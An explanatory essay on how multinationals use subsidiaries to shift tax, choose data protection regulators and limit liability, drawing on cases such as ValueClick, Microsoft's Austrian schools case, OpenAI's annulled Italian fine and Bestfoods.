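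In 2010, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, held that Zimmer Limited, a British seller of orthopaedic products, had no permanent establishment in France because its French commissionaire could not legally bind the company.

### Who decided the contracts at ValueClick

ValueClick, an American online advertising group, used a variant. Its Irish company, later renamed Conversant International, held the rights to the group's intellectual property outside North America, according to International Tax Review's *Conseil d’Etat recharacterises the existence of a PE in the digital economy*. The Irish company itself signed the contracts with French advertisers. A French sister company looked for customers and provided administrative help, officially as a support service. Orbitax reports that the French company received its costs plus a margin, so its taxable profit stayed small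 however much the advertisers spent.

The Paris administrative court of appeal found no permanent establishment, because the French company had no power to bind the Irish one. The Conseil d'État (2020) reversed that decision in December. The Irish company had written the standard contract and set the general prices, but the French company's employees chose whether to sign up an advertiser and did all the work needed to conclude the contract. The Irish company then added a signature that the court called automatic. The court ruled that a French company has the power to bind a foreign one if it regularly decides on transactions that the foreign company merely endorses.

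It took the same approach to value added tax (VAT). The advertising service ran on servers outside both France and Ireland, but it counted as located in France because French staff could set up a customer's account and give them full access without further help from the group.

The ruling left open how much profit France could tax. Meier, Calloud and El-Rouah (2020), in *Permanent Establishment*, note that the tax authority could also have taxed the same profit by arguing that the French company's fee was too low, since companies in a group must charge each other roughly what independent firms would. In the invented example, either method could bring up to €9 million back to France. The choice of method affects penalties, however, because when a foreign company has an undeclared permanent establishment, the French authority will usually allege a concealed activity, which carries an automatic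 80% penalty and lets the authority go back ten years.

Such a penalty greatly changes the calculation in the introduction. Suppose France taxes the €9 million and Ireland refunds its own tax on it. Without a penalty, the group loses only the €1.9 million it had saved, so the attempt was worth making however likely detection was (leaving aside legal fees and interest). The 80% penalty adds €2.4 million to the loss, so the arrangement is worth trying only if the chance of reclassification is below about 44%.

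### The 2015 definition and the countries that declined it

The OECD's *Preventing the Artificial Avoidance of Permanent Establishment Status, Action 7* (2015) had already proposed changing the treaties to solve the problem. It was part of a project on "base erosion and profit shifting", or BEPS. Under the new wording, a foreign company has a permanent establishment where an intermediary's activities are meant to lead regularly to contracts that the foreign company will perform, unless the intermediary runs an independent business. It no longer matters whose name is on the contract. The report also proposed a rule to stop groups from splitting a business into small operations that would each qualify for an exemption meant for minor activities such as storage.

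Changing thousands of bilateral treaties one by one would have taken decades, so countries negotiated a multilateral treaty, first signed in 2017, that amends many of them at once. The Kluwer International Tax Blog (2020) explains that Article 12, which contains the new rule on agents, treats commissionaires as permanent establishments. But the article is optional, so it changes a bilateral treaty only if both countries accept it.

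Many countries did not adopt Article 12 of the multilateral treaty. The United States never signed the treaty, and Ireland opted out of the article, so the France–Ireland treaty kept its old wording. Rödl & Partner notes that Poland's reservations leave its permanent establishment rules unchanged whatever its treaty partners choose. The Netherlands reserved its position on the whole article. Australia and the United Kingdom also declined it, and Ivanova's *The Multilateral Instrument* compares their reservations with the measures they had enacted on their own, which included taxes on diverted profits in both countries.

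In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness told the House of Commons finance committee that Canada had refused the provisions because few other countries had accepted them and because accepting them might not have been in Canada's favour. The company would often have been resident in Canada, so a wider definition would have moved tax revenue to Canada's treaty partners. A country with many multinationals and few foreign sellers has the same reason to refuse, even if it dislikes tax avoidance.

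French courts partly closed this gap. The accounting firm EY (2020) observed that the ValueClick ruling in effect matched the OECD's test of whether the agent plays the principal role in contracts that the foreign company routinely approves without material changes. The match is probably incomplete, because the court's digest cites the Zimmer decision as consistent with the new one, since both required the agent's powers to legally bind the foreign company. ValueClick's Irish company signed the contracts and was bound by them, whereas a true commissionaire's contracts do not bind the company it sells for. The older, cruder commissionaire structure may therefore still work under an unamended treaty.

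### The principal purpose test

The multilateral treaty also contains a much broader rule, the principal purpose test. An authority can refuse a treaty benefit, such as a lower tax on dividends, if it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining the benefit was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement. The company keeps the benefit if it can show that granting it would fit the object and purpose of the treaty.

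Countries had to adopt some protection against treaty abuse, and the principal purpose test was the default. International Tax Review's *MLI implementation shakes up international tax treaties* reports that most signatories kept it. By July 2017, twelve had added a simplified "limitation on benefits" rule, which lists the kinds of company that qualify for treaty benefits.

The test is harder to plan around than a definition, because changing who signs a contract does not change why the group set up the structure. But the words "one of" make it very broad. Suppose a company opens a regional headquarters in Ireland because it can recruit engineers there and the tax is low. Both may be principal reasons, in which case the company must rely on the exception, and it may not learn whether it qualifies until an audit years later.

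### What vague rules cost firms that act in good faith

The ValueClick case later showed how expensive that uncertainty can be. French law spares a company the concealed-activity penalty if the company proves that its error was excusable. In 2021 the Paris appeal court decided the case again and accepted that there was a permanent establishment, but cancelled the penalties. It reasoned that the courts had adapted the traditional definition to digital businesses only after the years in dispute. Some commentators had also seen the 2020 ruling as new law, calling it either a reversal of earlier case law or a new definition of permanent establishment (Villemot and Lay, 2021).

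In April 2025 the Conseil d'État disagreed and allowed the penalties. It reasoned that its 2020 ruling had only applied existing criteria to a particular case, and that Irish corporate tax was much lower than French tax. The second reason suggests that a company with a lot to gain from a mistake will find it harder to convince a court that the mistake was innocent.

Coin, Gouthière and Le Mentec (2025), in *Territorialité*, criticise both parts. The court compared headline rates without working out what the company actually paid in either country. It also accepted too readily that the company should have known the law. The court's legal adviser had relied partly on OECD commentaries from 2003 and 2005, which were guidance and did not directly answer the question. Coin and colleagues suggest that the length of the litigation is an argument that the error was excusable.

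That last argument is a good one. Google won a similar case before the same appeal court in April 2019, although the law firm LPA (2021) thought the victory would probably not have survived a rigorous review by the Conseil d'État. If appeal judges could read the law in the companies' favour, a company's lawyers could do so in good faith. But ValueClick's managers knew that the Irish signature was a formality, which no outside lawyer could be sure of. A fair penalty rule would probably distinguish a mistaken reading of the law from a contract that misdescribes who does what.

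Firms with ordinary commercial structures also bear some of the burden. SOGECAP, the life insurer of the French bank Société Générale, sold policies in New Caledonia through a sister bank that acted as its broker. The local tax authority claimed that the broker was SOGECAP's permanent establishment. SOGECAP won in two courts because the broker could not alter the policies or negotiate their terms, and also sold a competitor's life insurance. Coin and colleagues describe the structure as common in the market, but SOGECAP had to go through an audit and two rounds of litigation to confirm that it was acceptable.

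A company can reduce this risk by asking the French authority for an advance ruling on whether it has a permanent establishment. This helps companies willing to describe their business truthfully, but is much less attractive to those whose structure depends on avoiding close scrutiny.

### How much profit moves to tax havens

Besides using commissionaires, a group can charge its subsidiaries high interest on internal loans, or have them pay royalties to a company that owns the group's patents and trademarks. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) estimates the combined effect of such methods from national statistics on foreign-owned companies.

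Researchers have estimated profit shifting by comparing profits with wages. Local firms in tax havens typically earn 30 to 40 cents of pre-tax profit for every dollar they pay in wages, much like local firms elsewhere. Foreign-owned firms in Ireland earn $8. The researchers assumed that, without profit shifting, foreign firms in each haven would be as profitable as local ones, and they counted the excess as shifted. For example, if local firms earned 40 cents per dollar of wages, foreign firms that paid $10 billion in wages would be expected to earn $4 billion. If they booked $80 billion, the other $76 billion would count as shifted.

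In 2015, multinationals shifted $616 billion in profits, or 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries. An earlier draft from 2018 had put the share at close to 40%, and Forstater (2018) published a detailed response to that draft. Reallocating the shifted profits would raise corporate profits by about 20% in high-tax European Union countries, 10% in the United States and 5% in developing countries.

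Tørsløv and colleagues calculate that differences in capital, such as foreign firms owning more machinery, explain at most a tenth of the profitability gap in havens. Better technology from research is not a good explanation either, since only 8% of the research staff in American multinationals' foreign affiliates worked in havens in 2014. The method can also underestimate profit shifting, because some "local" firms are multinationals based in the haven that shift profits there themselves. The exact share of profits shifted depends on the researchers' assumptions, with an upper bound of 43%, but a gap as large as the Irish one is very hard to explain without profit shifting.

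### A minimum tax on the whole group

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a 15% minimum tax, known as Pillar Two. It applies to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. That revenue is measured in consolidated accounts, which combine the parent and all its subsidiaries, so a group can't get under the threshold by splitting itself into smaller companies. Some American AI laws also use revenue thresholds.

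The group then calculates its tax rate in each country by dividing the tax it pays there by its profit there, using figures based on the consolidated accounts. If the rate is below 15%, it owes the difference on that profit, after a deduction linked to payroll and physical assets. The group in the example pays 12.5% on its €29 million of Irish profit, so if it is large enough for the rules to apply, it owes a top-up of 2.5%, or €725,000 before the deduction.

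Three rules determine who collects the top-up. The low-tax country may charge it first. If it does not, the parent company's country can charge it under the income inclusion rule. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule. A haven that charges nothing therefore does not protect the group from the top-up.

The minimum tax requires the group to make a calculation every year, but no one has to establish who negotiated a contract or why the group chose Ireland. The ValueClick litigation, by contrast, required detailed evidence about one French office, and the highest court ruled twice, more than four years apart. Like the bank consolidation rules adopted after 2008, the minimum tax covers the whole group.

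The group test, however, only sets a minimum rate. It leaves the profit where the group booked it, so France may receive none of the top-up on sales to French customers. It also removes only part of the incentive to shift profits. At France's present rate of 25%, moving €9 million of profit to a country with no corporate tax would save €2.25 million without the minimum tax and €900,000 with it, again ignoring the deduction. Governments that want to tax profit where the work is done still need a test like the one in ValueClick.

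### The exemption for American groups

The system also depends on countries agreeing to apply it to one another's companies. In June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exclude groups with an American parent from the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the justification was the strength of existing American taxes on domestic and foreign profits. The OECD published the detailed "side-by-side" arrangement on 5 January 2026. According to RSM, 147 countries and territories agreed to the arrangement, which covers financial years from 1 January 2026, and only the United States qualified for it at the time.

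An American group can now choose to have its top-up under those two rules set to zero. Suppose it books $100 million of profit in a country with no corporate tax or top-up tax. Other countries could previously have claimed up to $15 million in total, less a credit for American tax on that profit, but now they can claim nothing and only the American rules apply. The American rules pool income from different foreign countries, so high taxes in one can offset low taxes in another. Low-tax countries can still charge American groups their own top-up taxes.

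Tørsløv and colleagues found that American multinationals shifted more than half of their foreign profits in 2015, compared with about a quarter for other multinationals. They also found that roughly half of all shifted profits went to American parents. The exemption therefore covers the groups that had used havens the most. The figures predate the 2018 US minimum tax on foreign profits, so they can't show how much revenue other countries will lose.

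The European Commission confirmed on 12 January that the arrangement applies under the EU's minimum tax directive (RegFollower). Elsewhere, the details depend on national law, and EY (2026) advises American groups to monitor how each country implements the arrangement. The OECD has promised a review by 2029, which could lead to further changes (Skadden 2026).

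## Data protection: choosing a role and choosing a regulator

An Irish subsidiary can legally lower an American technology company's tax and determine which authority enforces the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) against the company. The GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, also gives firms different duties depending on their role in handling people's data, so a company can try to choose its role as well as its regulator.

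### Controllers and processors

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. A processor handles the data for the controller and follows its instructions. If a hospital keeps patient records on a cloud company's servers, the hospital is the controller and the cloud company is its processor.

| Matter | Controller | Processor |
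|---|---|---|
| Legal ground for using the data | Must have one, such as consent | Relies on the controller's |
| Explaining the use to people | Must inform them | No direct duty |
| A person's request for their data | Must answer, normally within a month | Must help the controller answer |
| Data breach | Must normally notify the authority within 72 hours | Must notify the controller |
| Security | Must protect the data | Must protect the data |

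The GDPR's controller and processor roles are the closest legal precedent for the AI Act's provider and deployer. The AI Act puts most duties on the firm that supplies a system, whereas the GDPR puts most on whoever decides how to use the data, which is often the supplier's customer. A software supplier therefore gains if its contract names the customer as controller.

The supplier gains most when the customer can't do what the law requires. Suppose 1,000 schools use the same software. If the supplier is a controller, it has to explain what the software does with pupils' data. If only the schools are controllers, each has to explain software it didn't write, and the supplier can refer every parent back to the school. In Austria, penalties are also lighter because national law exempts public authorities from GDPR fines.

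A supplier named as a processor in its contract becomes a controller by law if it decides for itself why and how to use data. But someone has to find out what the supplier is doing before anyone can enforce this.

### Microsoft and the Austrian schools

In August and September 2023, the father of an Austrian pupil asked Microsoft what data it held on his child, who used Microsoft 365 Education at school. Microsoft told him that the school was the controller. The school accepted responsibility only for the pupil's email address, according to PPC Land's *Austrian regulator orders Microsoft to stop tracking school children*. CyberInsider's *Austrian DPA finds Microsoft 365 illegally tracked students* reports that the father was referred back and forth between Microsoft, the school and the education ministry, and that none of them could explain what data the software collected. The privacy group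 noyb filed two complaints about the case in June 2024.

By then the EU Court of Justice had ruled twice on firms that denied being controllers. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German training company ran a page on Facebook. Facebook tracked visitors with cookies, small files stored on their devices, and gave the company anonymous statistics about them. A regional authority ordered the company to shut the page down because nobody had told visitors about the tracking. The company argued that Facebook was responsible for the data processing. The Court held the two jointly responsible, even though the company never saw the underlying data, because it had created the page that let Facebook collect the data and could choose criteria for the statistics.

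The Court limited this principle in *Fashion ID* (2019). An online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, which made every visitor's browser send data to Facebook, even if the visitor had no Facebook account. The shop was a joint controller for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with them later, because it had no influence over that. The shop therefore had to tell visitors about the transfer and obtain any consent needed for it. A visitor who wanted to know whether the data had ended up in an advertising profile had to ask Facebook.

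Austria's data protection authority also looked at actual influence when it held Microsoft's American parent company, the ministry and the school jointly responsible in October 2025. It found that Microsoft had not fully informed the ministry about the processing, which made it practically impossible for schools to inform pupils, according to noyb. Digital Watch's *Austrian DPA finds Microsoft 365 Education violates GDPR* reports that the authority also told Microsoft to explain what it meant by using data for "business modelling" and whether it shared data with companies such as LinkedIn and OpenAI.

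In a second decision in January 2026, the authority gave Microsoft four weeks to stop placing tracking cookies on the pupil's device. CyberInsider's *Microsoft ordered to halt illegal tracking of children in Austria* notes that neither the ministry nor local administrators could switch the tracking off. Microsoft told AFP that it was reviewing the decision and that the product met data protection requirements.

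### Did joint responsibility close the gap?

Joint controllership closes much of the gap in principle. A person can exercise their rights against any of the joint controllers, and each one that bears some responsibility for the damage can be liable for all of it. A supplier can't avoid being a joint controller by writing "processor" into a contract, nor can a customer by saying that it never saw the data.

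The rulings were slow to help the Austrian family. The Court had decided both cases years before the father wrote to Microsoft, yet he was still sent from one organisation to another, and a decision took two more years. Joint responsibility doesn't give a school more information about the software. The banks that worked with Synapse had a similar problem, because they owed duties to depositors but a contractor kept the records.

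The rulings can also lead regulators to act against the weaker firm. When the *Wirtschaftsakademie* case returned to Germany, the Federal Administrative Court held in 2019 that the authority could act against the training company instead of Facebook, partly because Facebook was unwilling to cooperate and action against it might not succeed. The company finally lost in 2021, ten years after the original order. Acting against the company may have been the quickest way to stop the tracking on its page, but it didn't affect tracking on the millions of other pages.

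Who counts as a joint controller in similar cases remains unsettled. In July 2025 an administrative court in Cologne held that the German government's press office was not jointly responsible with Meta for data collected through the government's Facebook page. A test based on influence is harder to manipulate than one based on contracts, but ordinary users may need a court to tell them whom to ask about their data.

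### One lead authority for each company

Microsoft also argued in Austria that its Irish subsidiary was in charge of Microsoft 365 in Europe. If that had been right, the Irish Data Protection Commission would have led the case under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop".

The one-stop-shop applies when a company's use of data affects people in several countries of the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The authority in the country where the company has its main or only EEA establishment becomes the lead authority, which investigates and drafts a decision. Other affected authorities can object within four weeks. If the authorities can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, made up of all the national authorities, resolves the dispute, and the lead authority must follow its ruling. The other authorities can still handle purely local cases and take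 urgent temporary measures.

This saves a company from facing up to 30 parallel investigations that might reach different results. It also makes the location of the main establishment valuable. Before the GDPR, a German authority could act against Facebook's German subsidiary even if its Irish subsidiary was responsible for the data, as the Court also confirmed in *Wirtschaftsakademie*.

A nominal office in Dublin does not make the Irish authority a company's lead regulator. Zallone (2026), in *L'Europa val bene una birra*, summarises the board's 2024 opinion, under which a company's European headquarters counts as its main establishment only if it decides why and how to use the data. If an American parent makes those decisions, no national authority has the lead and each can act on its own. The Austrian authority rejected Microsoft's argument because it found that the company made the relevant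 decisions in the United States. The rule puts substance over form, but it requires an authority to find out who decided what inside a multinational, much as the French courts had to do with ValueClick.

### Facebook moves 1.5 billion users

Just before the GDPR took effect, Facebook changed which of its companies held the contracts with many users outside Europe. Until then, everyone outside the United States and Canada had a contract with Facebook Ireland. The GDPR covers the activities of a controller established in the EU even when its users live elsewhere, so people in Brazil or India would have gained rights against the Irish company. In April 2018 Facebook confirmed that it would move about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America to terms with its American parent, while Europeans stayed with Facebook Ireland.

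Facebook told Reuters that it applied the same privacy protections everywhere, whichever company a user had a contract with, and that European law required particular wording in its terms. That may have been true of the app's settings, but a user in Brazil could no longer rely on the GDPR to enforce those protections, and Facebook could withdraw its voluntary promise to provide them.

The change has two signs of arbitrage listed in the introduction. It came weeks before a duty took effect, and the service stayed the same. It is less clear whether the change defeated the purpose of the GDPR. European legislators mainly wanted to protect people in Europe, and the other users would have been covered only because Facebook had earlier given them an Irish contract for its own convenience.

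### Ireland's enforcement record

Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft all have their European bases in Ireland, so critics accuse such companies of forum shopping, or choosing a lenient regulator. In its account of the Microsoft case, noyb (2026) says that American technology companies regularly claim Irish jurisdiction because the Irish authority is "known to hardly enforce EU law".

The Irish authority's headline figures suggest the opposite, but TikTok accounts for almost all of its 2025 total. The authority imposed €530.77 million in fines that year, bringing its total since May 2018 to €4.04 billion, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. That was 46% of the €1.15 billion that MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025* gives for all the national authorities together. The Law Society of Ireland's *‘Unprecedented’ caseload for data watchdog* shows that €530 million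 of it came from TikTok, so all the other fines totalled less than €1 million.

Collecting fines is a bigger weakness. In September 2025 noyb claimed that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of its fines, a figure repeated in PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close*. At that rate, Ireland would have collected about €24 million of the total fines at the end of 2025. The figure comes from a critic and partly reflects court delays, because an Irish fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it. Still, a company has less reason to fear a large fine if it can delay payment for years.

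The authority has also been reluctant to investigate. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against it over a complaint about Meta filed nearly seven years earlier, on the GDPR's first day. In the WhatsApp case, other authorities objected to its draft decision, and the board made it raise the fine, which was set at €225 million in 2021.

Helen Dixon, who led the Data Protection Commission until 2024, answered such criticism in 2023 by pointing out that Ireland had imposed two thirds of Europe's fines the previous year. The authority reports that it concluded 208 cross-border complaints as lead authority in 2025, 43% more than the year before. It had 53 cross-border inquiries open at the end of the year, according to William Fry's *A Record Breaking Year*, and 295 staff, according to Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report*. The foreword to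 the authority's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) also notes a rise in lawsuits by companies over these inquiries, which would be unlikely if it never ruled against them.

The authority has done its most useful work on AI without issuing fines. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause the training of AI models on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and technical safeguards, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). In August 2024 the authority went to court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

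Weak enforcement isn't unique to Ireland either. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines, worth €47,000 together. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon, although it largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules. The companies can also point out that many of them settled in Ireland long before the GDPR existed. Facebook did so in 2008, ten years before the one-stop-shop began, so that system can't be why it chose Dublin. The better criticism is that the system makes Europe depend on one authority's resources and judgment to oversee so many large companies.

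### OpenAI's Irish company and the Italian fine

OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so every national data protection authority there could investigate it. Italy's authority, the Garante, acted first. The order of events later determined the outcome of the case.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| 20 March 2023 | A fault exposes some users' data to others |
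| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI incorporates OpenAI Ireland |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante temporarily bans ChatGPT's use of Italians' data |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante opens formal proceedings |
| 15 February 2024 | The Irish authority recognises OpenAI Ireland as the company's European establishment |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million |
| 18 March 2026 | A Rome court annuls the fine |

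The Garante had concluded that OpenAI trained its models without first identifying a legal ground for using people's data, informed people poorly, failed to report the breach and had no system for checking users' ages. The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) did not examine these findings. It held that the Garante should have handed the case to the Irish authority as soon as that authority recognised the subsidiary.

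The judge, Damiana Colla, relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board. Under that opinion, a company that creates its main or only European establishment during an investigation benefits from the one-stop-shop, and the case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been made. The Garante had sent Ireland the infringements it considered ongoing and kept those it considered finished, arguing that the opinion covered only ongoing ones. The judge noted that the board had written "mainly" about ongoing infringements, which did not exclude the rest. She added that the Garante's distinction would force a court to judge the substance of a case before deciding who was competent to hear it. Other authorities had already passed their files to Ireland.

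A cut-off at the final decision is clear and prevents two authorities from claiming the same case, but the company under investigation can influence when the change happens. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, also doubt that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If it can't, no authority in Europe can. They think the question may need to go to the EU Court of Justice.

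Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment, which about a dozen authorities are investigating. Suppose twelve authorities each have a 50% chance of imposing a €15 million fine, for an expected total of €90 million. If DeepSeek opened a genuine subsidiary and had it recognised before any of them reached a decision, then under the Rome court's reasoning, none of them could fine it.

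There is no proof that OpenAI planned it this way. The court made no finding on intent, and OpenAI incorporated the Irish company six days before the Italian ban. OpenAI had also told European users around the end of 2023, before the formal proceedings began, that the Irish company would become the controller of their data on 15 February. A company with millions of European customers has obvious reasons to open a European office. But the court dated the transfer of power from the Irish authority's recognition and made no finding on where OpenAI decided how to use the data. The Austrian authority treated that question as decisive for Microsoft.

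The early intervention did reduce the risk to users. Within weeks of the temporary ban, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and introduced age checks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. Launching without these measures cost the company no money. The annulled fine was the only final GDPR penalty in Europe over the launch of ChatGPT, so there is no precedent on whether the original training was lawful. As of June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

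### Italy's other route and the 2025 reform

In November 2026 Italy's Garante fined Meta's Irish company €805 million without going through the Irish data protection authority. Facebook's Android app had been reading users' photo galleries to suggest pictures to post. Users had granted access through one general permission that did not make this use clear. The Garante applied Italy's version of the ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law on access to people's devices (Wraight, 2026, *Italy's Garante fines Meta €805m over Facebook access to Android photos*). Meta argued that the Irish authority was responsible, but the Garante replied that the ePrivacy rules have no one-stop-shop.

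Meta calls the fine disproportionate and plans to appeal (Scott, 2026, *Italy's €805M Penalty Against Meta Platforms*). It could instead comply with the Garante's orders and pay half, or €402.5 million (Rijo, 2026, *Meta can halve Italy's €805m Facebook fine by complying, decision shows*). If the decision is upheld, other countries could use the same route, but it would not have helped much against OpenAI, because the ePrivacy rules cover reading data from someone's phone and not training a model on text from the public internet.

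The EU has also tried to make the one-stop-shop faster. A regulation adopted in November 2025 gives the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision in an ordinary cross-border case, and up to 12 more in a complex one. It also harmonises the rules on when authorities must accept a complaint and requires the lead authority to share its view of the main issues with the other authorities early on. During negotiations, critics warned that the regulation would create about ten types of procedure and slow enforcement further.

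The new rules apply from April 2027. Their deadlines would have helped in the seven-year Meta complaint, and they leave a company less time to restructure during a case. But the lead authority will still depend on where the company has its main establishment, so on the Rome court's reading, a foreign AI company could launch first and choose its regulator later.

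## Liability: placing hazardous work in thinly funded companies

A company can also use a subsidiary to limit what it pays when its work injures people. Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose the money they put into it but don't have to pay its debts. This protects parent companies as well as individual shareholders, so if a subsidiary owes more in damages than it owns, the victims normally can't collect the rest from the parent.

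### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court orders it to pay. Such a company has too little reason to prevent harm, because it bears only part of the cost.

Suppose a large company plans a chemical plant with a 1% chance each year of an accident that causes $500 million of harm. A safety system costing $2 million a year would cut the chance to 0.2%. Expected harm would fall from $5 million a year to $1 million, so the system is worth buying, and the company would buy it if it ran the plant itself. If a subsidiary with $10 million in assets ran the plant instead, the subsidiary could lose no more than that, so the system would save it only $80,000 a year in expected damages.

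| Yearly cost | Parent runs the plant | Subsidiary runs the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Safety system | $2m | None |
| Expected damages the group pays | $1m | $0.1m |
| Expected harm that others bear | None | $4.9m |
| Total | $3m | $5m |

The group saves $2.9 million a year, while the total cost rises by $2 million. The subsidiary would need $250 million in assets before the safety system paid for itself. Large companies can also be judgment-proof if the possible harm exceeds their total assets, as it might in a catastrophe caused by a very capable AI system.

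*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) describes how Allied Chemical contracted out production of the pesticide Kepone in 1973. The contractor, Life Sciences Products, was a small firm owned and run by two former Allied employees. Allied sold it the raw materials and bought the pesticide. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and both firms illegally discharged the chemical into the James River. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the firm was worth $32 and never paid.

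Alberini and Austin note, however, that it is unclear whether wealthier firms are always more careful when the size of the damage is uncertain. A firm bankrupted by an accident would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway, so precautions are cheaper for a firm close to insolvency.

### Did hazardous work move to small firms?

Companies have an unusually good chance of escaping liability for workplace carcinogens, because workers may fall ill decades after exposure. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that firms would exploit this delay by handing dangerous stages of production to separate companies. They tested this with regressions on the entry of small firms into US industries between 1967 and 1980. They linked a change in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial shifts in how many small corporations entered risky sectors.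 Many entered the industries with the highest potential liability.

The evidence is indirect. A new small firm in a dangerous industry may have taken over work from a large company, or it may have been a competitor. Federal workplace safety regulation also expanded in the early 1970s, and small firms may have found it easier to avoid inspectors.

Alberini and Austin looked for the same pattern in chemical spills from 1987 to 1995, when the number of US states that imposed strict liability for cleaning up hazardous sites rose from 27 to 40. Under strict liability, a polluter pays even if it was careful. States with serious spills were more likely to adopt the policy. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that strict liability was associated with about half as many spill injuries. Without the adjustment, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as comparable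 states without it.

In states with strict liability, injuries rose with the number of small manufacturers but had no clear relationship with the number of large ones. In the other states, injuries rose with the number of large manufacturers. This pattern is consistent with dangerous work shifting to small firms under strict liability, though state totals can't show which firms gave work to which.

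Gormley and Matsa (2011), by contrast, found in *Growing Out of Trouble?* that firms facing liability risk expanded instead of making themselves judgment-proof. They followed 2,209 listed American firms in industries whose workers had been exposed to chemicals that the government later classified as carcinogens. These firms grew about 10% larger than similar firms, often by buying unrelated businesses that produced a lot of cash. The firms closest to bankruptcy grew most. Expansion gave them more money to pay future claims.

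The two findings are compatible because Gormley and Matsa studied liability for exposure that had already happened, which a firm can't shed by selling the plant, while Ringleb and Wiggins studied who would do dangerous work in the future. Not all the exposed firms built up reserves. Firms whose managers faced stronger outside pressure from shareholders paid out more cash instead, which also put money beyond the reach of future claimants.

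Firms also sell dangerous operations outright. Duchin, Gao and Xu found that after environmental incidents, companies sold polluting plants to buyers that faced less environmental pressure and had supply-chain relationships or joint ventures with the sellers. Pollution did not fall after the sales. The sellers gained better environmental ratings and lower compliance costs, so avoiding legal damages may not have been their main motive.

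### What the Bestfoods ruling changed

The best evidence on parent companies and subsidiaries comes from a US Supreme Court ruling on the 1980 law known as Superfund, which makes the "owners or operators" of a polluted site pay to clean it up. Cleaning up the worst sites costs $43 million on average. Federal appeals courts had disagreed about when a parent counted as an operator. Some thought it was enough that the parent controlled the subsidiary, or could have done so. Others held a parent liable only if they could "pierce the corporate veil", that is, disregard the legal separation between the two companies because someone had abused it.

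In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the broader tests for parent liability. A parent is now liable only if a court pierces the corporate veil or if the parent itself ran the polluting facility. Appointing the subsidiary's directors and approving its budgets are not enough.

The ruling gave parent companies more protection in some regions and changed little in the others. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) used this difference as a natural experiment. The data came from the EPA and covered plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. About half the plants were in regions where the ruling had strengthened protection. The paper compared the change in emissions at these plants with the change at plants in other regions, including plants with the same parent.

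Toxic emissions into the ground, the main target of Superfund, rose by 5% to 9% relative to those at the other plants. The increase was about 17% for plants with publicly traded parents. Plants with no parent company showed no increase, so a regional economic boom or a change in local attitudes is unlikely to explain the rise.

Akey and Appel found no measurable change in production or employment, but plants made about 16% fewer pollution-reducing improvements to their production processes. The drop was larger in some versions of the analysis. The changes were concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker credit scores, as the theory predicts, because the parent's protection matters only when the subsidiary can't pay.

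The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Plants report their own emissions, and nearly 85% of the records show none into the ground, so the estimated percentage depends partly on how the researchers treat zeros. They got similar results with one alternative treatment, and when they left out one region at a time. The ruling left other waste regulations in force, which probably limited the damage. Stronger liability protection for parent companies could have a larger effect in an industry with fewer safety rules.

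### How the law can reach the money

Piercing the veil is the oldest remedy, but courts use it sparingly. Gormley and Matsa think subsidiaries give parents little protection, because courts can hold a parent responsible for a company set up with too little money to pay foreseeable damages. Akey and Appel cite research that courts rarely, if ever, pierce the veil for too little capital alone, and their own results suggest that parents do value the protection. In the example above, the group would have a financial reason to buy the safety system only if courts made the parent pay in at least about 49% of accidents.

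A broader rule would make the parent liable whenever it controls the subsidiary. One argument for limited liability is that it lets people invest in companies they can't supervise. That argument is weaker for a parent, which can supervise its subsidiary, though a parent may still have a good reason to stop one failed venture from ruining its other businesses. A drawback of the *Bestfoods* rule is that a parent can become liable by sending its own engineers to run a dangerous plant. Neither rule affects an independent small firm much, although an owner who mixes personal and company money risks losing limited liability. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill with a clause against using corporate structure to avoid liability for AI harms, but the governor vetoed it.

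Courts can also undo some transfers of money. *Environmental Spinoffs* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) describes fraudulent conveyance law, which lets creditors recover assets that a debtor moved out of their reach shortly before bankruptcy. This law is less useful when a subsidiary never had much money, or when the harm appears many years after the transfer.

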